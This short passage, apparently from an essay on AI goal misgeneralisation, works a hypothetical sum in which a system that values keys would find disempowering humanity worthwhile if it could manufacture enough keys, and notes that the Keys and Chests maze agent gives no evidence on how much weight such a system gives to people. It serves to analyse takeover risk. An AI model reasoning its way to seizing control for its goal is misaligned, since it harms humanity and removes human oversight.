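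Suppose a system gives each key a value of 1 and counts the disempowerment of humanity as a loss of 1,000. Taking control would be a net loss if the system could never get more than 10 keys, but a large net gain if it could then manufacture 10 million. Whether a wrong goal is dangerous therefore depends on how value increases with the amount obtained, how much the system could obtain, and how much weight it gives to people. The agent in Keys and Chests provides no evidence about that weight, because its maze contained no people and its reward did not depend on them.
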